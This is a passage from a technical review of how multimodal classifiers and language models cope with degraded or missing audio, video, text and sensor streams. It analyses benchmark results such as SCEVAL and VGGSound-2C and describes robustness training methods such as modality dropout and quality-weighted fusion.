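|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAVM | 65.8% | 27.4% | 78.1% | 48.1% |
| CAV-MAE | 65.5% | 35.5% | 88.1% | 58.2% |
| EquiAV | 61.9% | 33.8% | 86.0% | 63.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 26.8% | 11.1% | 51.0% | 23.6% |
| ImageBind | 28.2% | 10.3% | 52.5% | 26.8% |
| Wav2CLIP | 24.3% | 5.0% | 52.7% | 17.3% |

The other two models, TBN and TIM, identify actions in the kitchen videos. TBN lost 21.7 points at naming the object involved and 13.6 at naming the action, while TIM lost 17.9 and 10.6.

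UAVM processes sound and picture separately and averages the scores. Maharana and colleagues attribute its large loss on VGGSound-2C to the lack of exchange between the streams. This explanation is doubtful, because UAVM and CAV-MAE also use different encoders, and both lost 30 points on Kinetics-2C.

Accuracy differed widely between kinds of damage, which the averages don't show. CAV-MAE's accuracy on VGGSound-2C fell to 17.3% with compression but only to 54.9% with interference. Accuracy generally fell steadily as severity rose, though with interference it levelled off for some models.

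Even at severity 5, damaged clips keep much of the information needed to recognise them. Thirty volunteers watched 30 difficult clips from VGGSound-2C and picked the right label about 89% of the time. This figure isn't a fair benchmark for the models, because the volunteers chose from 20 labels and the models from 309.

Maharana and colleagues also damaged one stream at a time for CAV-MAE, which makes it possible to check for additivity. These are its losses in points at severity 5, without test-time adaptation (updating the model on unlabelled test data as it arrives):

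| Dataset | Bad video | Bad audio | Sum | Both bad | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound-2C | 9.5 | 15.0 | 24.5 | 30.0 | +5.5 |
| Kinetics-2C | 12.6 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 | +10.2 |

With both streams degraded, the model loses more accuracy in percentage points on each benchmark than the sum of its losses with each stream degraded alone. This also holds when losses are measured as proportions or in log-odds. If each kind of damage removed a fixed share of the remaining accuracy, the model would score 43.2% on VGGSound-2C and 69.4% on Kinetics-2C. If the losses added up in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, it would score 40.6% and 64.0%. Its actual scores are lower, at 35.5% and 58.2%.

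The likely reason is redundancy between the streams. When only the soundtrack was degraded, the classifier could often still identify the class from the picture, and vice versa. When both were degraded, neither could make up for the other. The way VGGSound's clips were chosen probably adds to this redundancy. The joint loss is 30 points on both datasets, but the single-stream losses differ, with sound mattering more on VGGSound-2C and the picture more on Kinetics-2C.

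*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in self-driving research. It tested six systems that detect objects from cameras and a laser scanner. Losing some of the camera views, some of the frames or most of the laser echoes did little harm on its own. Losing laser echoes together with either camera views or frames did substantial harm, which testing each fault alone would not have revealed.

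To test whether losses from degraded streams are additive, we need scores for clean inputs, each stream degraded alone, and both degraded together. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) reports that a driving system that weights its sensors equally scored 14.7 with a degraded camera, 16.2 with a degraded laser scanner and 10.8 with both degraded. The joint loss is greater than the sum of the separate losses only if the clean score is below 14.7 + 16.2 − 10.8 = 20.1. The three scores also varied by five to six points between runs, so even a known clean score might not show whether the joint loss is greater or less than that sum.

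### Questions about text, picture and sound

Results from SCEVAL, the test in *Modality Fault Lines*, suggest the opposite. Kang and colleagues gave 14 models 273 multiple-choice questions, each with text, a picture or video frames, and sound. The questions come from three existing collections: 100 from Social-IQ, which covers social situations, 77 from OmniBench and 96 from VALOR. The test uses 14 kinds of damage, four for text, seven for the picture and three for sound, at severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70. At 70, the software deletes 70% of the words or mutes 70% of the soundtrack.

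At severity 70, five kinds of damage lowered scores the most. On average over the 14 models, visual noise lowered scores by 11.4 points, dropped words by 11.3, shuffled words by 11.2, muting part of the sound by 7.5, and cutting part of it out by 7.2. Low resolution lowered scores by only 0.8 points, out-of-focus blur by 1.2 and motion blur by 2.4. The effect of some kinds of damage varied widely between models. For example, visual noise lowered Baichuan-Omni-1.5's score by 15.7 points but Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's by only 3.3.

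The loss from damaged text is hard to interpret because the paper describes the question as fixed but elsewhere describes the damage as applied to "the question/evidence text". If the question lost words, some models may have answered wrongly because the question was unclear.

To study joint damage, Kang and colleagues tested four of the models in 29 conditions. The main conditions combine dropped words, visual noise and muted sound at different severities. The table shows how many points higher the models scored than they would have if the losses from each type of damage simply added up.

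| Model | Text and picture | Text and sound | Picture and sound | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.5 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.9 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 11.6 |

All 16 averages are positive, so the joint losses were less than additive. Guessing can't explain this, because it would give 25% accuracy with four options, while additive losses predict averages of at least 54%. But five of the 16 results, including three of the four for text and picture, could easily be due to chance (p above 0.05).

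A less-than-additive loss would make sense for this kind of task. A question and a picture are often synergistic, because the answer is in the picture but the question is needed to identify it. Damage to either can make the answer wrong, and damage to the other then does no further harm. Failures across all 14 models fit this account. On 17 of the clean questions, at least ten models failed. The number of such questions rose by 42 when 30% of the words were missing, by 58 with heavy visual noise and by 86 with both, which is less than the sum of 100.

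The models were also more often confident in their wrong answers when several streams were damaged. On clean inputs, the four models expressed high confidence in an average of 17% of their wrong answers. This rose to 27% in a condition with damaged text and picture, and to 32% in the worst condition with all three streams damaged.

### Scores that rise with more damage

Some of the joint scores are hard to believe. The table gives accuracy with each kind of damage at severity 70.

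| Model | Dropped words | Visual noise | Dropped words and noise | Shuffled words | Shuffled words and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.57% | 73.57% | 77.75% | 75.54% | 83.85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.40% | 67.79% | 71.43% | 70.33% | 73.86% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 64.10% | 70.37% | 65.88% | 65.20% | 72.69% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 63.14% | 65.41% | 65.05% | 61.38% | 72.58% |

All four models did better with dropped words and image noise than with dropped words alone. With 70% of the words missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently did 5.2 points better when the image was also noisy. With shuffled words and image noise, all four models did better than with either kind of damage alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 0.3 points of its accuracy on undamaged inputs.

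Noise adds no information about the answer. Adding it to the picture could still help if an intact picture misled the models whenever the text was damaged, but that seems unlikely for all four.

Differences in which questions were scored could explain at most 1.9 of the 5.2 points. The damaged pictures and sounds that the human checkers rejected probably belonged to harder questions. However, they rejected only 2.4% of the copies for visual noise at severity 70, and text damage didn't go through this filter. Even if Gemini 3.1 Pro had got every rejected case wrong, counting those cases would lower its joint score only from 77.75% to about 75.9%.

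Unusable answers could explain more of the gap. In the tests with two damaged streams, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a valid answer to 266 of the 273 questions, and the accuracy figures exclude the other seven. Also counting those as wrong would lower the score to about 73.9%, still above 72.57%. This is an extreme assumption, and the tests with only one damaged stream probably had some unusable answers as well. The remaining gap is small enough to be chance, but together these explanations account for the whole difference only under generous assumptions.

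Rejections matter much more for sound. The checkers rejected 19% of the muted soundtracks at severity 30 and 35% at severity 50, so the additive prediction combines scores from all the questions with scores from a smaller, probably easier set. This may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.2% with mild visual noise and mild muting, three points above its clean accuracy.

The paper's figures also conflict. In one table, Gemini 3 Flash averages 72.27% over four conditions with all three streams damaged. Another table lists 11 such conditions, including those four, and has no score below 72.81%. An average can't be lower than every score in it, so the tables must come from different runs or different sets of questions.

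Kang and colleagues also report that the worst condition for each of the four models combined mildly damaged text (30% of words dropped) with heavy visual noise (severity 70). Their detailed results show this for only two:

| Model | Accuracy in the condition said to be worst | Lowest accuracy in any joint condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.60% | 73.92%, all three streams damaged |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.14% | 70.14%, the same condition |
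| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 63.01% | 63.01%, the same condition |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 63.45% | 63.42%, all three streams damaged |

The difference is negligible for MiniCPM-o 4.5 but 2.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A weaker version of the claim is better supported. With heavy visual noise, all 14 models scored 0.5 to 3.6 points higher when 70% of the words were missing than when 30% were. However, the models answered the same questions and were probably given the same damaged copies, so a quirk in those copies could have affected all of them.

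SCEVAL is therefore reasonable evidence that damage to several streams can lower performance by less than the sum of the separate losses, but weak evidence of how much less. An error of a few points wouldn't change the sign of Gemini 3 Flash's results, which are far from additive, but it could easily reverse Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's result for text and picture.

Testing every combination of damage levels on the same examples avoids much of this uncertainty. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) combines six levels of image blur with six levels of random word replacement for every example. The 36 conditions include the clean inputs and every level of damage to one stream alone, so interactions can be measured on the same examples. But the image and text give conflicting evidence in that study, so its results wouldn't show how well an intact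 stream compensates for a damaged one when the two agree.

### Damage with a common cause

Real faults often affect several streams at once. A weak connection can degrade both the sound and the picture of a video call. *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption* (2024) notes that rain interferes with cameras and laser scanners at the same time. Nine of the 13 kinds of damage in *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) affect both sensors.

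How much a common cause matters depends on the interaction. If stream 1 is bad in a share p₁ of cases, stream 2 in a share p₂, and both in a share p₁₂, the average loss is

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₁₂I

If losses were exactly additive, *I* would be zero, and the average loss would be the same whether or not the faults coincided. For CAV-MAE, coinciding faults increase the average loss. Suppose sound and picture are each bad in 10% of clips. If the faults are independent, both are bad in 1% of clips, and the average loss is 2.5 points on VGGSound-2C and 2.1 on Kinetics-2C. If they always coincide, the average loss is 3.0 points on both benchmarks, and it is concentrated in fewer clips, each of which is much more likely to be misclassified.

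A simulation of a common cause must damage both streams realistically. Liu and colleagues set fog by visibility, from 300 metres down to 50, and adjust the laser scans and images to match. Maharana and colleagues instead pair separate severity scales for the two streams. At their highest snow setting, the recorded sound of snowfall has as much power as the clip's own soundtrack, making it far louder than snow usually is. Their paired results are therefore better read as tests of damage to both streams than as predictions of how a model would perform in a snowstorm.

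Degradation of several sensors at once doesn't explain every poor result in bad weather. *MambaFusion* (2026), which detects objects with cameras and a laser scanner, did 1.9 points worse in snow than its rival RoboFusion. The paper attributes this to snow degrading both sensors. But rain also degrades both, and MambaFusion did 1.7 points better than RoboFusion in rain.

Single-stream tests are still right for faults that hit one stream, such as a covered lens or a disconnected microphone, and they show which stream a model depends on. In *RobustA*, AlMarri, Liaqat and colleagues (2025) list weather, connection delays and broken equipment as causes of bad surveillance recordings, and they damage sound and picture separately. When they added fog to the picture and left the sound intact, the average precision of one detector of violent events fell from 78.4% to 58.7%, so the sound didn't make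 up for the foggy picture.

Tests that damage one stream at a time give, at best, a lower limit on the performance lost when both are damaged. If further damage never improves performance, the joint loss is at least as large as the larger of the two separate losses. For CAV-MAE on VGGSound-2C, this limit is 15 points, half of what the model lost when both streams were damaged. The sum of the separate losses isn't an upper limit, because when only one stream is damaged, the intact one can compensate for it.

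## When a degraded stream does more harm than a missing one

The drop from clean accuracy measures the effect of a fault, but it does not show whether the classifier would do better without the faulty stream. Noisy sound may still help a little, or it may cause an error that the classifier would have avoided by using the picture alone. Distinguishing these cases requires two more scores.

### Three comparisons for one degraded stream

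Suppose a classifier that uses sound and picture gets these results on one set of clips:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both streams clean | 80% |
| Sound noisy | 66% |
| Sound removed, same classifier | 70% |
| Single-input classifier trained on the picture | 74% |

The noise lowers the score by 14 points compared with clean input. This drop combines the effect of losing information to the noise with any harm from how the model uses what is left.

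The model scores 4 points lower with noisy sound than with no sound, so switching the sound off would help. Lost information can't explain this difference, because removing the sound loses even more information than adding noise to it. The model must be giving the noisy sound too much influence.

The fused model scores 8 points lower than the picture-only classifier. Keeping the noisy sound causes half of this gap. The other half arises because the fused model uses an intact picture less well than a classifier trained on pictures alone (70% against 74%).

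The last two comparisons can give opposite results. When Yarici and AlRegib added strong noise to the audio features of their kitchen videos, the baseline did 6.6 points better than with the audio features set to zero, but 4.7 points worse than a classifier trained on video alone. The noisy audio seems useful only when compared with the zeros, which probably disturbed the network more than the noise did. A model that does worse without a stream therefore isn't necessarily getting anything from it.

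Average accuracy can also change little when many individual decisions change. Removing a degraded stream changes accuracy by the share of examples that removal corrects minus the share that it spoils. If removal corrects 90 of 1,000 clips and spoils 70, accuracy rises by only 2 points, although 160 decisions changed.

### SCEVAL's missing-stream control

Kang and colleagues include this difference in SCEVAL as a measure for each stream m:

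M = accuracy with m missing − accuracy with m degraded

A positive M means that degrading a stream did more harm than removing it. Blank frames replace the removed picture, and silence of the same length replaces the removed sound. Removing the text leaves only the question and the answer options.

They report that, in all 14 models, M was negative for text (−4.27 points on average) and positive for picture (+1.93) and sound (+2.69). However, they don't say which degraded condition's score they subtracted. The table's recalculated columns use each model's lowest score at severity 70 with only that stream degraded, which is the choice most likely to make M positive.

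| Model | Text, reported | Text, recalculated | Picture, reported | Picture, recalculated | Sound, reported | Sound, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.04 | −9.42 | 1.18 | −2.59 | 1.90 | −0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.56 | −3.87 | 0.67 | −5.76 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −2.84 | −1.16 | 2.78 | 4.22 | 3.79 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −3.21 | −10.57 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 2.39 | 1.17 |
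| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.96 | −1.73 | 2.25 | −2.37 | 2.97 | −1.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −4.45 | −0.85 | 0.95 | −2.61 | 3.25 | 2.03 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | −5.26 | −10.43 | 2.68 | −12.26 | 3.12 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | −6.56 | −1.74 | 3.18 | −3.47 | 2.56 | 5.30 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −4.32 | −1.88 | 1.66 | −0.94 | 3.65 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −6.02 | −4.29 | 3.30 | −0.93 | 1.08 | 4.33 |
| OmniVinci-9B | −4.68 | −7.16 | 2.27 | −0.30 | 2.92 | 3.41 |
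| OLA-7B | −6.52 | −2.39 | 1.01 | 3.63 | 3.07 | 3.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | −3.27 | −0.28 | 1.83 | 0.35 | 1.32 | 4.68 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | −5.09 | −2.16 | 2.64 | 5.99 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

The result for text holds up, since damaged text was better than none for every model, but the result for the picture does not. When recalculated for the picture, M is positive for only five models, one of them by 0.01 points. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, for example, scored 58.11% without the picture, so its reported M of 2.68 implies a score of 55.43% with a degraded one. But its lowest score with only the picture degraded, at any severity, was 70.29%. The reported values for the picture must come from some other condition or run, and they are weak evidence that degraded pictures mislead these models.

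The result for sound is better supported, with a positive M for 12 of the 14 models. Muting gives the most direct comparison, because silencing 70% of a soundtrack differs from silencing all of it only in degree. Again, 12 models did worse with 70% silenced than with all of it silenced, and the average difference over all 14 was 1.7 points. That is only about five questions in 273, and all the models answered the same questions, so it could be a quirk of the test set. However, human checkers had rejected 56% of the soundtracks muted at this severity as uninterpretable, which probably left the easier ones and, if anything, made the difference smaller.

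### Radio sensors and foggy video

In *Diversity through Bounded Agreement*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that partly corrupted input from RFID (radio tags) could be more harmful than no RFID input at all. The finding comes from a test of DAGR, their training method, which penalises the features of paired streams only when they are more than a set distance apart. The test used XRF55, a set of recordings of people performing 55 actions, captured by millimetre-wave radar, Wi-Fi and RFID. They damaged the data from one sensor at a time by dropping random features, adding Gaussian noise or deleting random stretches of time.

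They also write that performance fell steadily as the damage grew. Both statements can be true for added noise, but not for dropped features or deleted stretches, where the most severe damage leaves no input at all. If accuracy is lower with partial damage than with the input missing, it must rise again before the input is completely gone.

The clean results suggest why RFID is the exception. X-Fi, one of the two fusion systems tested, reached 89.92% accuracy with radar and Wi-Fi, and adding clean RFID raised this only to 90.09%. In COMPASS, the other system, adding clean RFID lowered accuracy from 91.86% to 90.45%. M can also be written as the loss from degrading a stream minus the loss from removing it. If removing RFID lowers X-Fi's accuracy by only about 0.2 points, almost any damage that affects the decision will lower it more.

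Video surveillance gives the opposite result. In *RobustA*, AlMarri and colleagues tested a detector that used both video and sound. Fog made the video much less useful, but removing the video and leaving only the sound lowered average precision further, from 58.7% to 49.5%, so M was −9.2.

These two cases differ in how useful the stream was when clean. A degraded stream is likely to be worse than a missing one if it added little when clean, or if the damage creates evidence for a wrong class instead of only weakening the evidence for the right one. Severity also matters. In the example of two equally weighted sensors, the noisy one did harm only when its error variance was more than three times that of the clean one.

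Removing a degraded stream is likely to do more harm than keeping it if the stream is the main source of evidence and much of it is still usable. This is usually the case with gaps, which did less harm than losing the whole stream on most of the MuteBench datasets.

Whether a degraded stream does more harm than a missing one can also depend on how the system handles the missing stream. The cross-attention speech recogniser that Chang and colleagues tested got nearly every word wrong when zeros replaced all the video, so almost any damaged video would look valuable by comparison. The result would have been very different if the system had switched to a model trained on sound alone.

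### Dominant streams

A stream is dominant if the model's decisions depend mainly on it, even though other streams could contribute more. Joint training often produces a dominant stream because the stream that is easiest to learn from reduces the training error first, leaving the other encoders little error to learn from.

Results that Xia and colleagues collected on CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips of actors expressing six emotions, show how much a model's use of each stream depends on training. A model trained with PMR, a method meant to balance the streams, scored 55.1% from sound alone and 38.3% from the picture alone. With the same data and network design, a model trained with DGL, a newer balancing method, scored 62.2% and 70.3%. The picture therefore contained at least as much usable information as the sound, and the PMR model had missed much of it.

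Such a model has little to fall back on whether its soundtrack becomes noisy or is removed, so dominance makes both losses large. Which loss is larger depends on how confident the prediction from the damaged stream remains. In the earlier late-fusion example, a vague prediction from the sound left the decision based on the picture intact, but a confidently wrong one overturned it.

Dominance also explains why the single-input comparison is needed. A model that has hardly learned to use the picture does badly both with noisy sound and with no sound, so the difference between the two can be close to zero. Measuring how much better the decision could have been requires a classifier trained on the picture alone.

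### Features that combine streams

A classifier with late fusion can drop one stream's scores without changing the others. This isn't possible after early or intermediate fusion, because the later layers were trained on text features that already contain content from the image.

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, measured what happens when the image is then missing. They tested nine model designs on three yes-or-no tasks: detecting hateful memes, deciding whether a picture supports a sentence (SNLI-VE), and classifying chest X-rays with their reports (IU-XRay). For each of the 27 combinations they compared a model trained and tested on text and image, the same model tested without the image, and a text-only classifier. The text-only classifier had the same design, but received an empty image throughout training and testing. These are the F1 scores of six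 combinations:

| Model | Dataset | Text and image | Text-only classifier | Image removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | SNLI-VE | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 |
| Joined features | SNLI-VE | 86.22 | 81.84 | 73.04 |
| CLIP, averaged features | SNLI-VE | 76.62 | 76.52 | 74.15 |
| Cross-attention | Hateful Memes | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 |
| Cross-attention, larger encoders | Hateful Memes | 66.93 | 66.93 | 66.85 |
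| Cross-attention | IU-XRay | 84.57 | 80.97 | 80.00 |

The text-only classifier beat the model with its image removed in all 27 combinations. In 26 of them, the model with both inputs did best. The exception was the cross-attention model with larger encoders on Hateful Memes, where it tied with the text-only classifier.

Removing the image lowered performance by 4.74 points on average, with a range from 0.08 to 20.29. The text-only classifier scored 3.31 points higher on average than the multimodal model with its image removed. About 70% of the average loss therefore came from how the multimodal model handles text without an image, rather than from the lack of visual information.

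The text-only classifier led in all 27 combinations, but the size of its lead varied. In 11 of them it led by less than one point, and some of these leads were smaller than the variation between training runs. The large leads were mostly on SNLI-VE, where they averaged 6.9 points, compared with about 1.5 on each of the other two datasets.

The effect also appeared when Sui and colleagues removed the text from the cross-attention model's input and kept the image. An image-only classifier beat the fused model on all three datasets, by 1.7 to 4.3 points.

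To find out where the problem arises, Sui and colleagues compared the layers of each fused model with the matching layers of its text-only counterpart. For each layer, they found the input directions it responds to most strongly, then measured the average angle between the two models' sets of directions. In the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE, the angle was about 16 degrees in a layer where the streams interact, but only 2 degrees in the final classifier. Across the 27 combinations, a larger angle in the interaction layers went with a larger loss from removing the image, with a correlation of 0.91 after they put the results for each family of models on a common scale.

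This evidence is correlational, and differences in how useful the images are could produce the same pattern. Where images are more useful, training may change the interaction layers more, and losing the image will also hurt performance more. The 27 combinations also aren't independent, because they share three datasets. Cross-attention alone doesn't determine the loss, since the largest and smallest of the 27 losses both came from cross-attention models.

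Sui and colleagues took one interaction layer of the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE and rotated its main input directions three quarters of the way towards those of the text-only classifier. The score without the image rose from 66.35 to 74.41, closing about half the gap to the text-only classifier, while the score with both inputs fell by only 0.11 points, so that layer evidently contributed to the problem. In BLIP-2, a larger model that feeds image features into a language model, a similar edit raised the score by just 0.01 points, so the cause there must lie elsewhere or be spread over many layers.

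Their other diagnostic fits the explanation less well. They measured how far the features of misclassified examples lay towards the wrong class, compared with those of correctly classified ones. In the same cross-attention model, this gap was already 0.46 in the text features before they were combined with the image branch, and 0.44 just before the final decision. Different layers can have different scales, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. But a gap that exists before the streams are combined can't come from their interaction. It probably reflects sentences that are hard to classify without the picture.

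A simpler explanation for part of the loss is that the fused models had never received an empty image in training, whereas the text-only classifiers were trained without images. When Sui and colleagues retrained the cross-attention model on examples with and without images, its score without the image rose to 79.92, within two points of the text-only classifier. That training could also have changed how much the model relied on the image, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

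All of these tests removed the stream completely. They show that a fused model can be worse than a single-input classifier when a stream is missing, but none of them tested the same model with a blurred or noisy image.

### No sign that a stream is bad

A degraded stream usually isn't marked as degraded, so the fusion step has to detect the problem from the content. A general warning doesn't seem to be enough. In SCEVAL, accuracy still fell even though the instructions told every model that some of the text, picture or sound might be degraded, without specifying which.

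Kang and colleagues also tested whether models can ignore a stream that is irrelevant to the question. They took examples that could be answered from two streams and added a clean but unrelated third, such as the sound from another clip. Accuracy fell by 13.1 points, whereas an ideal model would have lost nothing because all the original evidence was still there.

Testers can measure a model's reliance on a stream by replacing it with unrelated content and recording whether the answer follows the replacement or the streams that still agree. Removing the stream doesn't allow this comparison. The Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark of Al Nazi and colleagues uses such swaps to measure how much models rely on each stream and whether they abstain when the evidence conflicts.

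Kang and colleagues ran a similar test within SCEVAL, and its ranking of the streams is the reverse of the one from removal:

| Stream | Average accuracy lost when removed | Answers that followed it when swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16.4 points | 66.7% |
| Picture | 12.6 points | 81.2% |
| Sound | 5.7 points | 82.0% |

Degrading a stream does more harm than removing it when the stream adds little to accuracy but can still change the answer. SCEVAL found this combination most consistently for sound. The percentages need caution, though, because some of the swaps matched the replacement to the original answer. If both versions support the same option, a model that follows the swapped stream gives the same answer as one that ignores it.

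A swapped stream isn't always worse than a missing one. Sui and colleagues tested a cross-attention model on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The model answered 50.8% correctly with the right images, 39.9% with images shuffled between questions, and 38.9% with no image. The difference between a wrong image and none was smaller than the variation between runs. In both cases, the model scored more than seven points below a text-only classifier, which got 47.2%.

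A model that can't tell which stream to trust could decline to answer, but in SCEVAL none of the 14 models explicitly refused more than six of the 273 questions when two or three streams were degraded. Yet when human auditors checked copies from the harshest condition with all three streams degraded, they found that the original answer was no longer defensible in about 15% of them. The low number of refusals may reflect the instructions more than any failure to notice the damage, because the models were told that exactly one option was correct and that they should still answer when evidence was degraded.

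## Training and weighting methods that limit the loss

Researchers can try to limit the loss from a damaged stream during training, at the fusion step, or after deployment, when the damaged data arrives.

### Removing streams during training

For each training example, modality dropout keeps a random subset of the input streams and masks the others entirely or replaces them with zeros. The label stays the same, so the model has to learn to predict it from the remaining streams. Dropout also trains neglected encoders, because when the dominant stream is missing, the error can fall only if another encoder improves.

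Designers choose how often to drop inputs during training. Palo and colleagues trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram and laboratory values. They kept all three inputs in 25% of draws, dropped one input in 45% and dropped two in 30%.

Kim and Riggan (2026), in *Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Reveals Implicit Identity in Valence-Arousal Features*, measured the effect of 20% dropout on models that estimate how positive and how intense a person's emotions are from face video and voice. This is a regression task, not classification. The score measures agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect. For the model with the VideoMAE video encoder, dropout changed the score little when both streams were present (0.382 with dropout, 0.373 without). With the sound set to zero, the score was 0.334 with dropout and 0.257 without. With the video set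 to zero, both versions were close to useless (0.030 and 0.021), so dropout doesn't guarantee that a weaker stream becomes a usable fallback.

The choice of which streams to drop during training also matters. In the linear model of Kim and Ghosh, if every part of the input has mean zero and variance 1, dropping stream 1 by setting it to zero causes an expected squared error of β₁² + g₁², the same as adding noise of variance 1. Among models that are perfect on clean data, training that drops each stream equally often therefore favours the even split. Training that drops only stream 1 moves the entire shared part to stream 2, the split that did worst in the earlier example when stream 2 was noisy. *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* describes a bias of this general kind in speech recognition.

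### Training on the worst single stream

In 2019, Kim and Ghosh developed two training algorithms based on their worst-case loss, which is the largest loss that results when noise is added to one stream at a time. Both algorithms alternate between clean and noisy batches to protect performance on clean data.

In each noisy training step, TrainSSN makes one copy of the batch for each stream and adds noise only to that stream. It computes the loss on every copy and updates the model on the copy with the largest loss. With n streams, this takes n + 1 forward passes and one backward pass. A variant, TrainSSNAlt, needs less computation because it skips the comparison and adds noise to each stream in turn, so it trains as much on the stronger stream as on the weaker one.

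Kim and Ghosh tested both on AVOD, which detects cars in 3D using a camera and a laser scanner (LIDAR). They trained it on 3,712 frames of the driving dataset KITTI. The camera noise was extreme, with a standard deviation of 191 on pixel values from 0 to 255. The table shows average precision on cars of moderate difficulty for a version of AVOD that averages the camera and LIDAR features.

| Training data | Clean | Worse stream noisy | Gap between the streams | Both streams noisy |
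|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 72.7 | 41.8 | 22.4 | 26.4 |
| Noise in both streams at once | 66.7 | 52.7 | 12.7 | 47.7 |
| TrainSSN | 67.1 | 62.1 | 3.4 | 55.4 |
| TrainSSNAlt | 67.6 | 57.6 | 8.7 | 56.2 |

TrainSSN raised the worst single-stream score by 20 points and nearly closed the gap between the two streams, but it lowered the score on clean data by 5.6 points. Kim and Ghosh describe the clean performance as preserved, which is true for easy and hard cars (losses of 0.1 and 0.4 points) but not for moderate ones.

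Training with noise in a single stream also did better than training with noise in both when both streams were noisy at test time. The linear model predicts the opposite. Kim and Ghosh attribute this to poor feature extraction combined with the limits of averaging. Noise this strong in both inputs probably leaves the encoders too little intact information to learn from.

A different fusion layer achieved part of the gain without adding noise during training. Kim and Ghosh replaced the average with a layer that learns which feature channels of the two streams to mix, favoring mixtures of only a few channels. This raised the worst single-stream score from 41.8 to 54.0 but lowered the clean score to 67.7. Adding TrainSSN raised the worst single-stream score further, to 60.4.

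They also thinned the inputs, keeping 16 of the scanner's 64 laser lines or one in four rows of the image. With the learned fusion layer, TrainSSN raised the worst score from 51.7 to 57.9 and lowered the score on clean inputs by only 1.4 points. Detectors have improved a great deal since 2019, so the scores are dated, but the comparison between training schemes is still informative because all the schemes used the same detector and data.

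### Training on one kind of damage and testing on another

Kim and Ghosh trained and tested each detector on the same kind of damage, so their results don't show whether training on noise also protects against thinning, or vice versa.

A comparison by Palo and colleagues suggests that training with missing streams does little to protect a model against noise. In their second task, a model predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 48 hours from records, physiological readings, X-rays and text. They tested every combination of missing streams. Separately, they damaged one stream at a time by setting some of its features to zero and then adding noise to all its features.

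| Model | AUROC lost with streams missing, in points | AUROC lost with one stream noisy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, trained on complete inputs | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| Modality dropout | 8.8 | 1.3 |

Dropout reduced the loss from missing streams by 1.8 points and the loss from noise by less than 0.1. Noise did little harm to begin with, so this is only weak evidence that dropout helps less against noise. A plausible explanation is that a missing stream looks the same every time, so a network can learn to handle it as a special case, while noise can push the features in many directions, none of which the network sees during dropout.

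Earlier results also suggest that training protects mainly against the kinds of damage it includes and closely related kinds. In MuteBench, Maestro, which was trained with whole streams removed, performed poorly on streams with gaps. Aliyev and Rustamov's detectors did better on H.264 video after training on H.264 than after training on JPEG.

### A product of weighted Gaussians

Training with damage changes a model once, for all examples. Quality weighting instead computes a reliability weight for each stream in each example.

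In the method of Palo and colleagues, each stream proposes a value for every hidden number z in the fused representation. The proposal is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², both computed from the stream's features. A small network also computes a reliability weight r between 0 and 1. The density of the Gaussian is proportional to

exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²)

Raising a Gaussian proposal to the power r multiplies its exponent by r. The result is a Gaussian with the same mean but a variance of σ²/r, so a lower weight r makes the proposal wider.

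The fusion step multiplies these weighted Gaussians together with a default one that has mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which gives

−½ [z² + Σ r(z − μ)²/σ²]

where the sum runs over the available streams. The number in front of z² inside the brackets is the precision of the result, or one over its variance:

P = 1 + Σ r/σ²

The terms that contain z but not z² then give the mean:

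mean = (1/P) Σ rμ/σ²

This is the inverse-variance weighting from the two-sensor example, plus the factor r and a default that pulls the result towards zero. A missing stream drops out of both sums.

Suppose one stream proposes 2 and the other proposes −1, both with a variance of 1, and the first stream has a weight of 1:

| Second stream | Precision | Fused mean |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
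| Weight 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| Missing | 2.0 | 1.00 |

If the second stream is noisy, a weight of 0.1 removes most of its influence. However, the formula doesn't ensure that noise lowers the weight. Palo and colleagues trained the weights only through the error of the final prediction, without any artificially damaged inputs. Also, r and σ² affect the result only through the ratio r/σ². A weight of 0.5 with a variance of 1 has the same effect as a weight of 1 with a variance of 2, so training can't determine r separately from σ².

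### Weights that rise under severe noise

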